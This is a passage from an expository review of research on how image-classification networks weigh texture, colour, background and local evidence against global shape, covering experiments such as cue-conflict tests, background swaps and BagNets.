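If blurring lowered J from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index would be 0.25. The group varied the strength of a blur and a grid-based warp, and compared accuracy at settings where the two did similar damage. All five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under the blur than under the warp. By this comparison, they rely more on texture than on shape.

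That reverses the 2025 ranking, but the filters changed as well as the method of comparison. Jiang and colleagues used a Gaussian blur, which softens edges along with surface detail. A typical blur reduced one of their measures of edge structure to 57% of its original value. Some of the loss they attribute to texture could therefore be a loss of local shape. Their warp also differs from a shuffle because it bends contours without cutting up and rearranging the picture. Matching the damage is an improvement, but the match holds only for the chosen measurements, which may not correspond to the information a network uses. The group limits its conclusion to these filters, models and pictures.

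Kayyam (2026) gave a second response in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the ICML conference. Kayyam faults the cue-conflict pictures for their textured backgrounds and the suppression study for leaving traces of the cues it was meant to remove. Kayyam's own experiment used artificial pictures, 28 pixels wide, in which every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so a network could learn to separate the two classes by either shape or texture. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks mostly followed texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so they both preferred texture and were better at using it.

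This shows that a network may pick up texture even when shape predicts the label perfectly. It is weaker evidence for Kayyam's claim that convolution causes the bias, because the advantage for texture alone also appeared in a vision transformer and in a plain network with no convolutions. The texture-only pictures were also filled with texture from edge to edge so that they wouldn't reveal a shape, so texture again covered more of the picture than shape did.

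### Texture in unedited photographs

Another way to study reliance is to leave photographs alone and compare those that happen to contain a class's usual texture with those that do not. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, did this with a measure called the Texture Association Value. They fed a network artificial pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "striped" or "honeycombed", and counted which object label it gave each one. The value for texture i and object class j is

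TAV_ij = PT_ij × (1 − TH_i) × PO_ij × (1 − OH_j)

PT_ij is the share of texture i's pictures that the network labels j. PO_ij is the share of texture pictures labelled j that show texture i. TH_i and OH_j are entropies. TH_i grows as texture i's labels spread over more classes, and OH_j grows as the pictures labelled j come from more textures. The value is high when the network gives label j to nearly all of texture i's pictures and to few other texture pictures, as it might with stripes and zebras.

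Hoak and colleagues then assigned a texture to each ImageNet test photograph and compared accuracy within classes. Accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher on photographs with the class's dominant texture than on those with other textures.

That gap is hard to interpret because of how the group assigned textures to photographs. The method compares the network's output for a photograph with its typical outputs for each texture and picks the closest match. If the network mistakes a photograph of a dog for a honeycomb, the method will tend to assign it a honeycomb texture, whether or not one is there. Wrong answers will therefore coincide with "wrong" textures partly because of how the method works. Ten graduate students checked a sample of these assignments by choosing among four textures for each picture. They agreed with the method more than 90% of the time on "hairy" and "fluffy",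 but only 13% of the time on "cobwebbed", below the 25% expected from guessing. The method may work for fur, but the 66-point figure is not a clean measure of reliance.

### How reliable are the cue-conflict pictures?

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each of the original pictures they saw. People got 78% of the shapes right and 42% of the textures. They also agreed poorly with one another about the textures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shapes. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In some pictures one cue has almost disappeared; in one, for example, elephant skin has made a keyboard unrecognisable.

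If people can barely identify many of the textures, their score of 95.9% partly reflects which cue they could make out. The networks had more trouble identifying the shapes. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the top answer matched the shape in about 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. When the networks could choose only from the test's own categories, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. For ResNet-50, the restriction hid how seldom the network recognised either cue but hardly changed the balance between them, since its shape bias was 22% with the restriction and a little under 20% without it.

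To test whether shape leaks into the texture cue, Kim and colleagues ranked the categories by how often networks recognised each one's texture in the cue-conflict pictures, then compared that ranking with similar ones for silhouettes and edge drawings. The rankings partly agreed, although they should be unrelated if the texture cue contained only texture. The shape cue had a problem too, because its ranking agreed with the one for edge drawings but not the one for silhouettes. That suggests the networks' shape answers depend more on local contours than on the outline of the whole object. The evidence is indirect, since categories that are easy for networks in every form would also make the rankings agree. But it is consistent with the pictures, because many of the textures contain recognisable pieces of objects.

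Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 source photographs per class. For a shape class, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture class, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline is left. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

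The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of 1,000:

Shape-Sens = (1/N) × sum over pictures of 1 / r_shape

Here r_shape is the rank of the correct label for a shape picture and N is the number of pictures. If the correct label came first, second and hundredth for three pictures, the score would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Texture-Sens is the same calculation for texture pictures. Networks A and B from the start of this section would get very different scores, because the two sensitivities are kept separate.

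When tested on each cue separately, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so it is about equally good at using either one. Yet on the original test, it follows texture in nearly four out of five of its scored answers.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, gives a real example of a misleading ratio. One ResNet-50 trained against fairly large changes of this kind had a shape bias of 74% on the original pictures, up from 22%. But its sensitivities on the new pictures were both lower than before, at 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture. When Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of networks' stored numbers from 32 bits to 2, shape bias on the original test also rose while the networks got worse at using both cues.

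REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues report a "preference", the shape score divided by the sum of the shape and texture scores, but no picture in the set makes the two cues conflict. The ratio therefore compares two abilities, measured on different classes, and does not show which cue a network would follow in a conflict. They validated the set partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised this ratio, which assumes that those methods work. When they used classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, the expected pattern disappeared. The white contours on black also look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on. Finally, Kim and colleagues count both whole outlines and small distinctive parts as shape, so a high Shape-Sens does not show that a network uses the whole shape.

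### What local shape leaves out

The original test can be defended against much of this criticism. Geirhos and colleagues mainly contrasted local texture with global shape, and their definition of texture allows for local shapes, so finding pieces of bottles or chairs in the textures does not contradict them. When they retrained a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs, it favoured shape on the same test pictures, despite the filled backgrounds and leaked contours. The pictures therefore contain enough shape for a ResNet-50 to use, but the ordinary ResNet-50 mostly did not use it.

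The suppression study measures something different, so it does not overturn that result. Jiang and colleagues, who argue that networks rely more on texture, also say that the two kinds of finding need not contradict each other. Older kinds of ImageNet-trained networks did tend to follow the texture cue when it conflicted with shape, provided "texture" includes colour and small pieces of shape. It is still unclear whether they rely more on surface pattern or on local shape in ordinary photographs, because the answer changed with the filters used.

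Neither answer means that these networks grasp global structure. A network that identifies a retriever by its ears, muzzle and paws relies on shape in the 2025 study's sense, but it could do so without registering where those parts are or how many there are. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when nine large squares of the picture changed places. The written version of Kayyam's argument, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes much of the dispute to confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of the whole.

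That 83% does not show that the network is unable to represent the arrangement. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the same shuffle, so by this measure they rely on global structure even less than ResNet-50 does. People can see when a dog's head is where its tail should be, but they can name the dog from the head alone. To find out whether a network has this ability, researchers need pictures in which the correct answer depends on the arrangement, like the wolf and the elephant that Doshi and colleagues built from the same sixteen patches.

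## Colour and background as shortcuts

The gold coat and the lawn in the retriever's photograph are evidence that doesn't depend on shape, so an extra pair of legs changes neither. Researchers often call such cues shortcuts, but a cue isn't a shortcut just because people find it odd.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new examples from the same source, but fails on examples from a different source. The intended rule works there too. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) expresses the failure as

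L_new(shortcut) ≫ L_new(intended)

where L_new is the average penalty for wrong answers on the different source. People also use "shortcut" for the cue that such a rule depends on.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes. The moons were also smaller, so counting white pixels would have worked in training too, and nothing in the training pictures indicated which rule the researchers wanted.

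Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task and on the pictures people will give the network. A leopard's spots form smaller rosettes than a jaguar's and lack the black dot that jaguars often have inside theirs, so they are a legitimate cue that helps to tell the two cats apart in a forest, a zoo or a snowfield. But the rule "anything with these spots is a big cat" is a shortcut, because it fails on leopard-print upholstery. In an often-repeated anecdote from the mid-2010s, a network trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of a leopard-print sofa as "jaguar". This was a single picture, with no plain sofa for comparison, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

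Grass is a simpler case because it is not part of a sheep. Shane (2018) reported in *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* that Microsoft's image-labelling service labelled green, hilly landscapes as having sheep when there were none. Image-labelling programs also labelled real sheep as cats when they were indoors, dogs when they were on leashes and flowers when they were painted orange. These are also anecdotes, since Shane was collecting funny mistakes and did not count how often the programs were right.

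### Colour as the only cue

Most controlled work on colour predates 2025. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of how well objects can be recognised by colour alone, in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*. They picked three sets of ImageNet classes that seemed to depend mainly on shape, texture or colour, cut the objects out of their backgrounds, and made three reduced versions of each object. The shape version was an estimated depth map, and the texture version was four grey patches from inside the object. The colour version was a blotchy image with no recognisable form, made by splitting the picture into waves of different widths and shuffling their positions while keeping the strength of each wave. They then trained a separate small ResNet on each version and another network to combine the three.

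The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns come from *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition (Appendix)* by Ge, Xiao and colleagues.

| Classes chosen for | Colour only, network | Colour only, people | All three cues, network | Shape and texture only, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (12 classes) | 71 | 16.8 | 95 | 94 |
| Texture (14 classes) | 65 | 11.1 | 90 | 89 |
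| Colour (17 classes) | 82 | 46.5 | 92 | 83 |

On the first set, blotches of colour were enough for 71% accuracy, but leaving colour out of the combined network lowered accuracy by only one point, so the information colour provided was almost entirely redundant. Removing colour lowered accuracy much more on the classes chosen for their colour.

Ge and colleagues describe the human results as similar to the networks'. The cues ranked in a similar order, but the networks were far more accurate on colour alone, partly because they had trained on hundreds of blotchy images per class while people saw two reference pictures. The blotches also contain information about texture, because the strengths of the waves reflect how much coarse and fine detail a picture had. The results were worse when Ge and colleagues instead used plain stripes whose widths showed how much of each colour the object contained.

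They also estimated how much each cue contributed to individual classes. Colour contributed 99.2% for the Kentucky warbler, a North American songbird, while shape contributed most for Bewick's wren, at 44.8%. In a set of vehicle pictures, colour was the main cue for military vehicles, all of which were green. By the definition above, plumage is a legitimate cue for a warbler because it is characteristic of the species and birdwatchers use it too, but green paint is a shortcut because a classifier relying on it would fail on a tank painted for the desert.

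### Removing colour and changing it

Converting a photograph to greyscale removes its colour with unusually little effect on the rest of the image. Jiang and colleagues found that four measures of texture and shape stayed at 99.4% or more of their original values, so any loss in a classifier's accuracy is probably due to the missing colour.

Removing colour reduces accuracy more when the classes are finer. Two breeds of dog that differ mainly in coat colour, for example, may be hard to tell apart in grey. With 16 broad categories, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* reported an average drop of 4.81% for three networks and 1.88% for people. With ImageNet's own, finer labels, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reported that the error rate of an older network, VGG-M, rose from 27.5% to 51.1% on a sample of ImageNet pictures.

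Individual classes also differ widely from the average. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tested GoogLeNet on greyscale pictures and found that its performance dropped by 60% for fruits and 67% for prepared dishes, but only 3% for wheeled vehicles and not at all for electronic equipment. The training pictures of the unaffected groups varied widely in colour, so colour could not have helped much in recognising them.

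Wrong colours harm classification more than missing ones. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) found accuracy highest with an object's usual colours, lower in greyscale and lowest with unusual colours. A wrong colour can count towards another class, whereas greyscale only removes evidence. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) swapped two of the three colour channels in ImageNet photographs, which left the shapes intact, and counted how many correct labels stayed correct. None of 31 did for the redbone, a reddish-brown hound, compared with 1.4% for oranges and 8.3% for school buses.

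Newer work confirms that colour matters, but usually less than other cues. Burgert and colleagues found that 94.2% of ImageNet classes depended more on local shape than on colour, and 77.6% depended more on texture than on colour, though different edits can damage images unequally, which complicates the comparison. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found that an ordinary ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9% to 62.4% when the images were grey. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when they rotated all the hues by certain angles.

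Kihara and colleagues then trained a second ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. The second network was less accurate than the first on colour images, at 69.7%, but more accurate on grey ones, at 64.6%. The same architecture can therefore depend less on colour when it is trained differently.

### Swapping the background

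The standard experiment on backgrounds is ImageNet-9, from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their surroundings. Some test pictures kept only the background. Others showed an object on the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random class.

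Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40 to 50% of the original pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds carry information about the class. Ordinary networks may not use all of that information, since networks trained on ImageNet scored only 12 to 21% when tested on backgrounds alone.

Xiao and colleagues measured the background's influence by pasting objects onto backgrounds from either their own class or a random one, then comparing the accuracy of classifiers on the two sets. Both sets contain cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy should come from the background. It was 6 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on unedited photographs, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones. Moving an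 object to another background of its own class therefore lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and using a random class's background instead lowered it by a further 6.

In the same study, Xiao and colleagues searched for the most damaging backgrounds and found that, in this worst case, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. They also concluded that a network needed the background for 35% of pictures. They counted any picture that the network classified correctly in its original form but incorrectly with a random background, so the 35% includes failures caused by clumsy pasting or a misleading new background.

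More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but wrong backgrounds misled them less. Recent models still rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including CLIP. They removed objects from images and used software to fill the holes. Six representative models still identified the missing object from 1,000 possible classes in 13.3% of cases on average. Placing objects on plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points.

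Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto scenes in nearly a million combinations. They ranked each pairing by how much the networks' weights for the two classes differed. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairings than for the most similar. Some of this drop came from differences between the cut-out objects. Adjusting for these and for size and position reduced the average drop from 14.5 points to 9.9, but every model still showed one. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with buildings or furniture, had the opposite effect.

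The most useful new numbers for animals come from *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background at a fixed size. The table gives the average change in accuracy across 20 classifiers, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on plain grey.

| Object | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
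| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

The background hardly mattered for dogs, so the lawn is probably not why a network classifies the retriever as a dog. The scoring may explain part of this. Li added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes under each label, which favours dogs because so many of the classes are dog breeds.

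Li also used these 20 classifiers to choose the hardest way of matching objects with backgrounds, then tested it on classifiers and photographs not used to choose it. Accuracy fell from 50.3% with random matches to 43.7% with the hardest one. Most of the fall came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise found that CLIP's vulnerability varies widely between classes, and that mostly the same classes are vulnerable across versions of the model. The classification method also matters. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to test each possible label and picks the one that best helps it reconstruct the picture. Because it counts reconstruction errors over every pixel, a large background can outweigh the object. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), such a classifier reached only 81.3% accuracy even with the background removed,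 compared with 97.1% for a baseline classifier.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

Grass and gold fur are at least cues that people can name. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a picture that would keep a network confident in its answer, whether or not that part made sense to people. Their program repeatedly removed the remaining pixels that mattered least to the network's confidence, and stopped before confidence fell below a set threshold.

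The first tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. On average, a network needed less than 5% of a picture, or about 50 pixels, to classify it with 99% confidence. One network scored 92.5% both on full pictures and on the chosen 5% alone. Four people shown such reduced pictures classified 19.2% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed only about 9% of a picture's pixels to classify it with 90% confidence. These pixels often lay near the border or outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels where people see nothing meaningful.

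The network may still use the other 91% of an ordinary photograph, which may also contain enough evidence to classify it. The remnants are also very unlike the photographs in training, so the network's confidence on them may be a poor guide to how it classifies normal photographs.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on the remnants to test whether these reflected real patterns in the data. The networks scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10 remnants and 71.4% on ImageNet remnants with 10% of the pixels. Networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels scored about 50%. Carter and colleagues concluded that the remnants are "valid statistical patterns" in the data.

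Another possible explanation is that the arrangement of the kept pixels encodes the first network's answer, because the program chose which pixels to keep by checking that network's confidence in its answer. A new network could then learn to predict the answer from the arrangement. This would fit the finding that a ResNet-18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, while another copy, trained from different random weights, got only 25.8% of them right. Carter and colleagues take the same result as a sign that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own selection. Their experiments do not settle which explanation is right.

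### Is it a mistake to use a valid statistic?

If grass really does predict sheep, using it doesn't seem to be an error. Suppose that sheep and dogs are equally common in a collection, and that grass appears in 80% of the sheep photographs and 20% of the dog photographs. A blurred animal on grass that looks equally like either is then four times as likely to be a sheep as a dog. A classifier that ignored the grass would make more mistakes. Xiao and colleagues similarly point out that people also use context, and may need it when an object is blurry. When they trained a network on random backgrounds, it relied much less on the background but was also less accurate on the original photographs.

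This is a good defence of using the background when the object is unclear, but a weaker one when the object is plain to see. Clear evidence of a sheep should outweigh a kitchen floor, but Bersch and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't. They examined a vision transformer patch by patch and found errors in which many patches pointed to the correct object but the model's final answer was something else. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was still among the model's top five predictions.

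The statistics also hold only for the collection of images they came from. With the same invented figures, a blurred animal indoors is four times as likely to be a dog as a sheep, so a classifier using them could mistake a sheep in a barn for a dog. Geirhos and colleagues describe a more serious case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and to use that hospital's rate of pneumonia. This method stopped working on scans from new hospitals.

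In each case the network did what its training rewarded, so the fault lies with whoever chose the data or used the network on images unlike those it was trained on. But "sheep" is still the wrong label for an empty field, no matter how many sheep photographs have grass in them. The mistake might go unnoticed on a photo-search site, but a farmer checking whether the flock has escaped would notice it.

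## Adding up local evidence without the whole

Gold fur, a patch of grass and the curve of an ear can each count towards a label. A classifier could therefore identify a retriever by scoring each small piece of the photograph separately and adding up the scores, without comparing the pieces. The last step of ResNet-50 has this additive form, but that alone does not show how the whole network works.

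### The last step as a sum

Call the 2,048 numbers at position i of ResNet-50's final 7-by-7 grid the feature vector f_i. Average pooling then gives a_d = (1/N) × sum_i f_id, where N is 49, the number of positions. Substituting this into the formula for the logit and swapping the order of the two sums gives

z_c = b_c + (1/N) × sum_i (w_c · f_i)

where w_c · f_i means that each number in f_i is multiplied by class c's weight for that feature and the products are added. The result is one score per position, the evidence for class c at that spot. The logit is the average of the 49 scores plus a constant.

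A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose there were only four positions, with scores of 6, 2, 0 and 0 for golden retriever. Their average is 2. Rearranging the feature vectors so that the scores become 0, 6, 0 and 2 would leave the average at 2. The averages for every other class would also stay the same, so none of the logits or confidences would change.

ResNet-50 may still be able to use the arrangement of a dog's parts, because moving the feature vectors is not the same as moving pieces of the photograph. If someone cuts out the retriever's head and pastes it over the tail, the network computes all 49 vectors again from the new pixels. Each vector has a nominal receptive field wider than the picture, so each may change, and so may the logit. In the extreme case, every f_i could encode the whole body plan, and the last step would average 49 copies of the same answer. The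 formula does not prove that a network adds up local evidence unless each f_i is itself local.

Information about an object's position in the picture can remain even after averaging. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a tiny photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network ending in average pooling to identify the cell. It was right every time, even with 49 cells. The network can do this by learning a separate map for each cell, because the average of a map still shows whether it responded. When the researchers shuffled the order of the averages before the final layer, accuracy on the 49-cell grid fell to between 21 and 24%, depending on how the network treated the picture's borders.

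Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) had accidentally found something similar in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. A yellow box near the bottom left of a source picture kept appearing near the bottom left of the textures they generated from it, although their texture statistics stored no positions. They found that some feature maps responded only along the edges of the picture, possibly because the network surrounds each picture with zeros. Both findings concern where something is in the frame. They don't show whether a network encodes where a tail is in relation to the hips, a question Islam and colleagues set aside.

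### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how far purely local evidence can go by building a network in which each f_i is local by design. They took the idea from an older method for sorting documents, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Before deep learning, bag-of-features models applied the same method to pictures by counting "visual words", which are clusters of similar small patches. The best of these models had the correct label among their first five guesses for about 75% of ImageNet pictures, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

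BagNets are ResNet-50 networks with most of the 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters. A 1-by-1 filter combines the maps at one position but takes in nothing from neighbouring positions, so it does not widen the receptive field. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses a BagNet as one branch of a classifier for muscle disease, describes the layout of the largest version. One 3-by-3 filter remains near the input and one at the start of each of the four later stages. Because the maps shrink along the way, these five filters widen the field to 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 pixels.

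Brendel and Bethge trained versions with fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of a 224-pixel picture, enough for the retriever's eye and some fur around it, but not for a head and a tail together. The network scores each patch for all 1,000 classes and averages the scores, as in the formula above. This time each score depends only on its own patch, so moving a patch's contents elsewhere moves its score and changes nothing else, except at the seams.

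BagNet-33 reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, an ordinary network, in the same paper. BagNet-17 scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning for images. Accuracy was lower again with 9-pixel patches, though the paper gives that result only in a chart. BagNets were slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images a second against its 570, but they let a researcher read off exactly how much each patch contributed to the answer.

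The patches that counted most towards "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. The main evidence for "groom" was the place where a suit meets a neck. BagNet-33 labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber slices looked like apple. Eyes and legs were important for recognising animals.

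Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. This is a thought experiment, and the result depends on the scores. Suppose a wheel adds 2 to the total, a frame 3 and a saddle 1. An ordinary bicycle then gets 8 and the five loose wheels get 10. If the frame added 6, the bicycle would score higher, with 11. Whatever the scores, the model cannot subtract points for wheels that are not attached to anything.

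### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

A BagNet's accuracy shows that local evidence is nearly enough to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge ran several comparisons to test whether VGG-16 and ResNet-50 use the same method, since accuracy alone doesn't establish this.

The simplest test compared the logits of the three BagNets with those of VGG-16. The correlations were 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88, rising with patch size. BagNet-33 and the ordinary networks also tended to do badly on the same classes. Neither result is strong evidence of a shared method, because any two classifiers that are usually right will give similar answers, and some classes are hard for all classifiers. Brendel and Bethge call the logit correlation only a hint.

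A better test uses the fact that the patches in a BagNet cannot affect one another. Suppose that covering the retriever's ear lowers its logit by 2 and covering a paw lowers it by 3. If the two are far enough apart, covering both must lower a BagNet's logit by exactly 5:

z(x) − z(x with every mask) = sum over masks i of [z(x) − z(x with mask i alone)]

In a network that combines distant parts of a picture, the effect of covering several parts together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if either the ear or the paw were enough for a high logit, covering one would lower the logit only a little, but covering both would lower it a lot. The test divided each picture into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. Replacing them all together removed about a quarter of the picture.

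VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts. The measure was a correlation, though, which can be high even when the two quantities compared are not equal. If covering all the squares at once always produced a loss three times the sum of the separate losses, the correlation would still be perfect.

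Brendel and Bethge also checked whether the patches that matter to a BagNet matter to other networks. They covered the 100 squares, each 8 pixels wide, that mattered most to BagNet-17, about 13% of the picture. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Covering squares chosen by four standard methods, which had full access to the network under test, lowered it less in every case. So these networks use many of the same small regions. But the test gives little evidence about whether they also use the arrangement of those regions, because covering an eye would also affect a network that checks whether the eye sits above a muzzle.

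Brendel told Quanta Magazine that deep learning had been a leap over the older models, but that "the leap is not as far as some people may have hoped for". His results support this well for VGG-16 and less well for deeper networks such as ResNet-152.

A later paper, *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), gives a reason not to infer one network's method from another's success. It tested networks on deciding whether a set of lines includes a closed contour, a task that seems to require the whole picture. BagNet-33 solved part of the task locally, because open contours often had a loose end on a short edge, which can be found in a small patch. An ordinary ResNet also did well, but tests on pictures that hid the loose ends suggested that it did not depend heavily on them.

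Doshi and colleagues found that BagNets scored near chance on pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, even though the joins between pieces could have provided local clues. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), which concerns classifiers for microscope slides, isolates this limit with a test that uses scattered handwritten digits. In one version, a set of 50 digits is positive if it contains a 9. In the other, positive and negative sets contain the same mix of digits, and a set is positive if certain odd digits lie close together. A model that scores each digit separately and adds up the scores can learn the first rule but can only guess at the second.

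### Classifying from texture statistics

Four years before BagNets, Gatys and colleagues found that a classifier could work nearly as well without a record of where features occur. They ran ImageNet pictures through VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and computed the Gram matrix of its last pooling layer. As in the elephant skin example, this table records which features occur together but not where. A simple linear classifier given only this table reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

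They also generated new pictures from the Gram matrices of an ordinary photograph. These pictures kept small regions intact but scattered them, so the objects were no longer whole. The intact regions were larger when the group matched statistics from more layers. Brendel and Bethge later tested VGG-16 on pictures scrambled in this way. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although they report that people find such pictures much harder to recognise.

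These numbers do not prove that VGG networks classify by texture alone. By the receptive-field formula, a unit in VGG-19's last pooling layer has a nominal field of 268 pixels, wider than the picture. Its features may already encode some spatial arrangement, which the Gram matrix would preserve. The scrambling program also matches statistics that a VGG network computes, so it tends to preserve whatever such a network responds to, including any arrangement. Brendel and Bethge could not extend the test to ResNets because the scrambling method does not work well with them, for reasons that were not fully understood.

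Gatys and colleagues thought their result was to be expected, since a picture's label does not depend on where things are. Moving the whole dog to the left does not change the label, but it does not follow that the position of its head relative to its body is irrelevant. For ImageNet's labels, though, that position may be close to irrelevant in practice.

### Doing without arrangement and not using it

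A network that can be trained to work without spatial information may still use it when it is available. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) tested both possibilities in VGG-16 on tiny images in 100 classes. They shuffled positions within the feature maps of the last 30% of convolutional layers during training, testing, or both.

| Shuffled in training | Shuffled in testing | Accuracy (%) |
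|---|---|---|
| No | No | 74.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 74.07 |
| Yes | No | 73.74 |
| No | Yes | 23.49 |

The network trained with shuffling lost almost no accuracy, while the ordinary network lost two thirds of its accuracy. So the task didn't require spatial information in the later layers, although the ordinary network had come to depend on it.

The 23% probably overestimates that dependence, because Fan and colleagues shuffled every map separately. Responses to fur and to an ear from the same spot ended up in different places, so the shuffling broke up the local evidence as well as its arrangement. Their ImageNet results were also less dramatic than those in the table. They could shuffle only the last 6% of ResNet-50's layers while keeping the loss of accuracy under one percentage point.

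### Spatial relations up to a point

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, designed a cleaner test. They moved whole feature vectors, which kept the features found at each location together, and they did this inside the network, which avoided creating seams in the image.

The researchers first trained networks with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels, then froze the weights. They trained a second network on top of each one that could combine features from across the picture. If classification only involves adding up local evidence, the second network should help little, and scrambling its input should make little difference. They tested this on ImageNet, on 37,322 photographs of animals in 50 classes, and on 75,471 black-and-white sketches in 125 classes, which have contours but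 no surface texture.

The second network raised accuracy a great deal on sketches when the first had a small receptive field, but only a little on ImageNet and the animal photographs. A version with 1-by-1 filters, which adds layers but cannot combine positions, hardly helped on any dataset. When the second network was trained on scrambled features, the gain on sketches shrank and the gains on both photograph collections vanished. So even the small improvement on photographs came from the arrangement of features, not the extra layers.

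Farahat and colleagues also scrambled the features only at test time. This did the most harm on sketches, less on ImageNet and the least on the animals. Swapping features only between neighbouring positions did much less harm than scattering them over the whole picture, so the damage came mainly from losing the larger arrangement.

Convolutional networks can therefore learn spatial relations between distant features, and they do so more when texture is missing. But even on sketches, widening the first network's field beyond 47 pixels brought little further improvement, and a 47-pixel square covers only 4 to 5% of the picture. The group found no evidence that the networks captured the global shape of an object.

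A second experiment fits this. The group cropped each picture repeatedly, keeping 75% of its width and height each time, until the network could not classify any smaller crop correctly. Networks with large fields could name objects from smaller crops than networks with small fields. The network with the largest field recognised zebras from just the face or some stripes. Its large field had evidently helped it to learn more distinctive parts.

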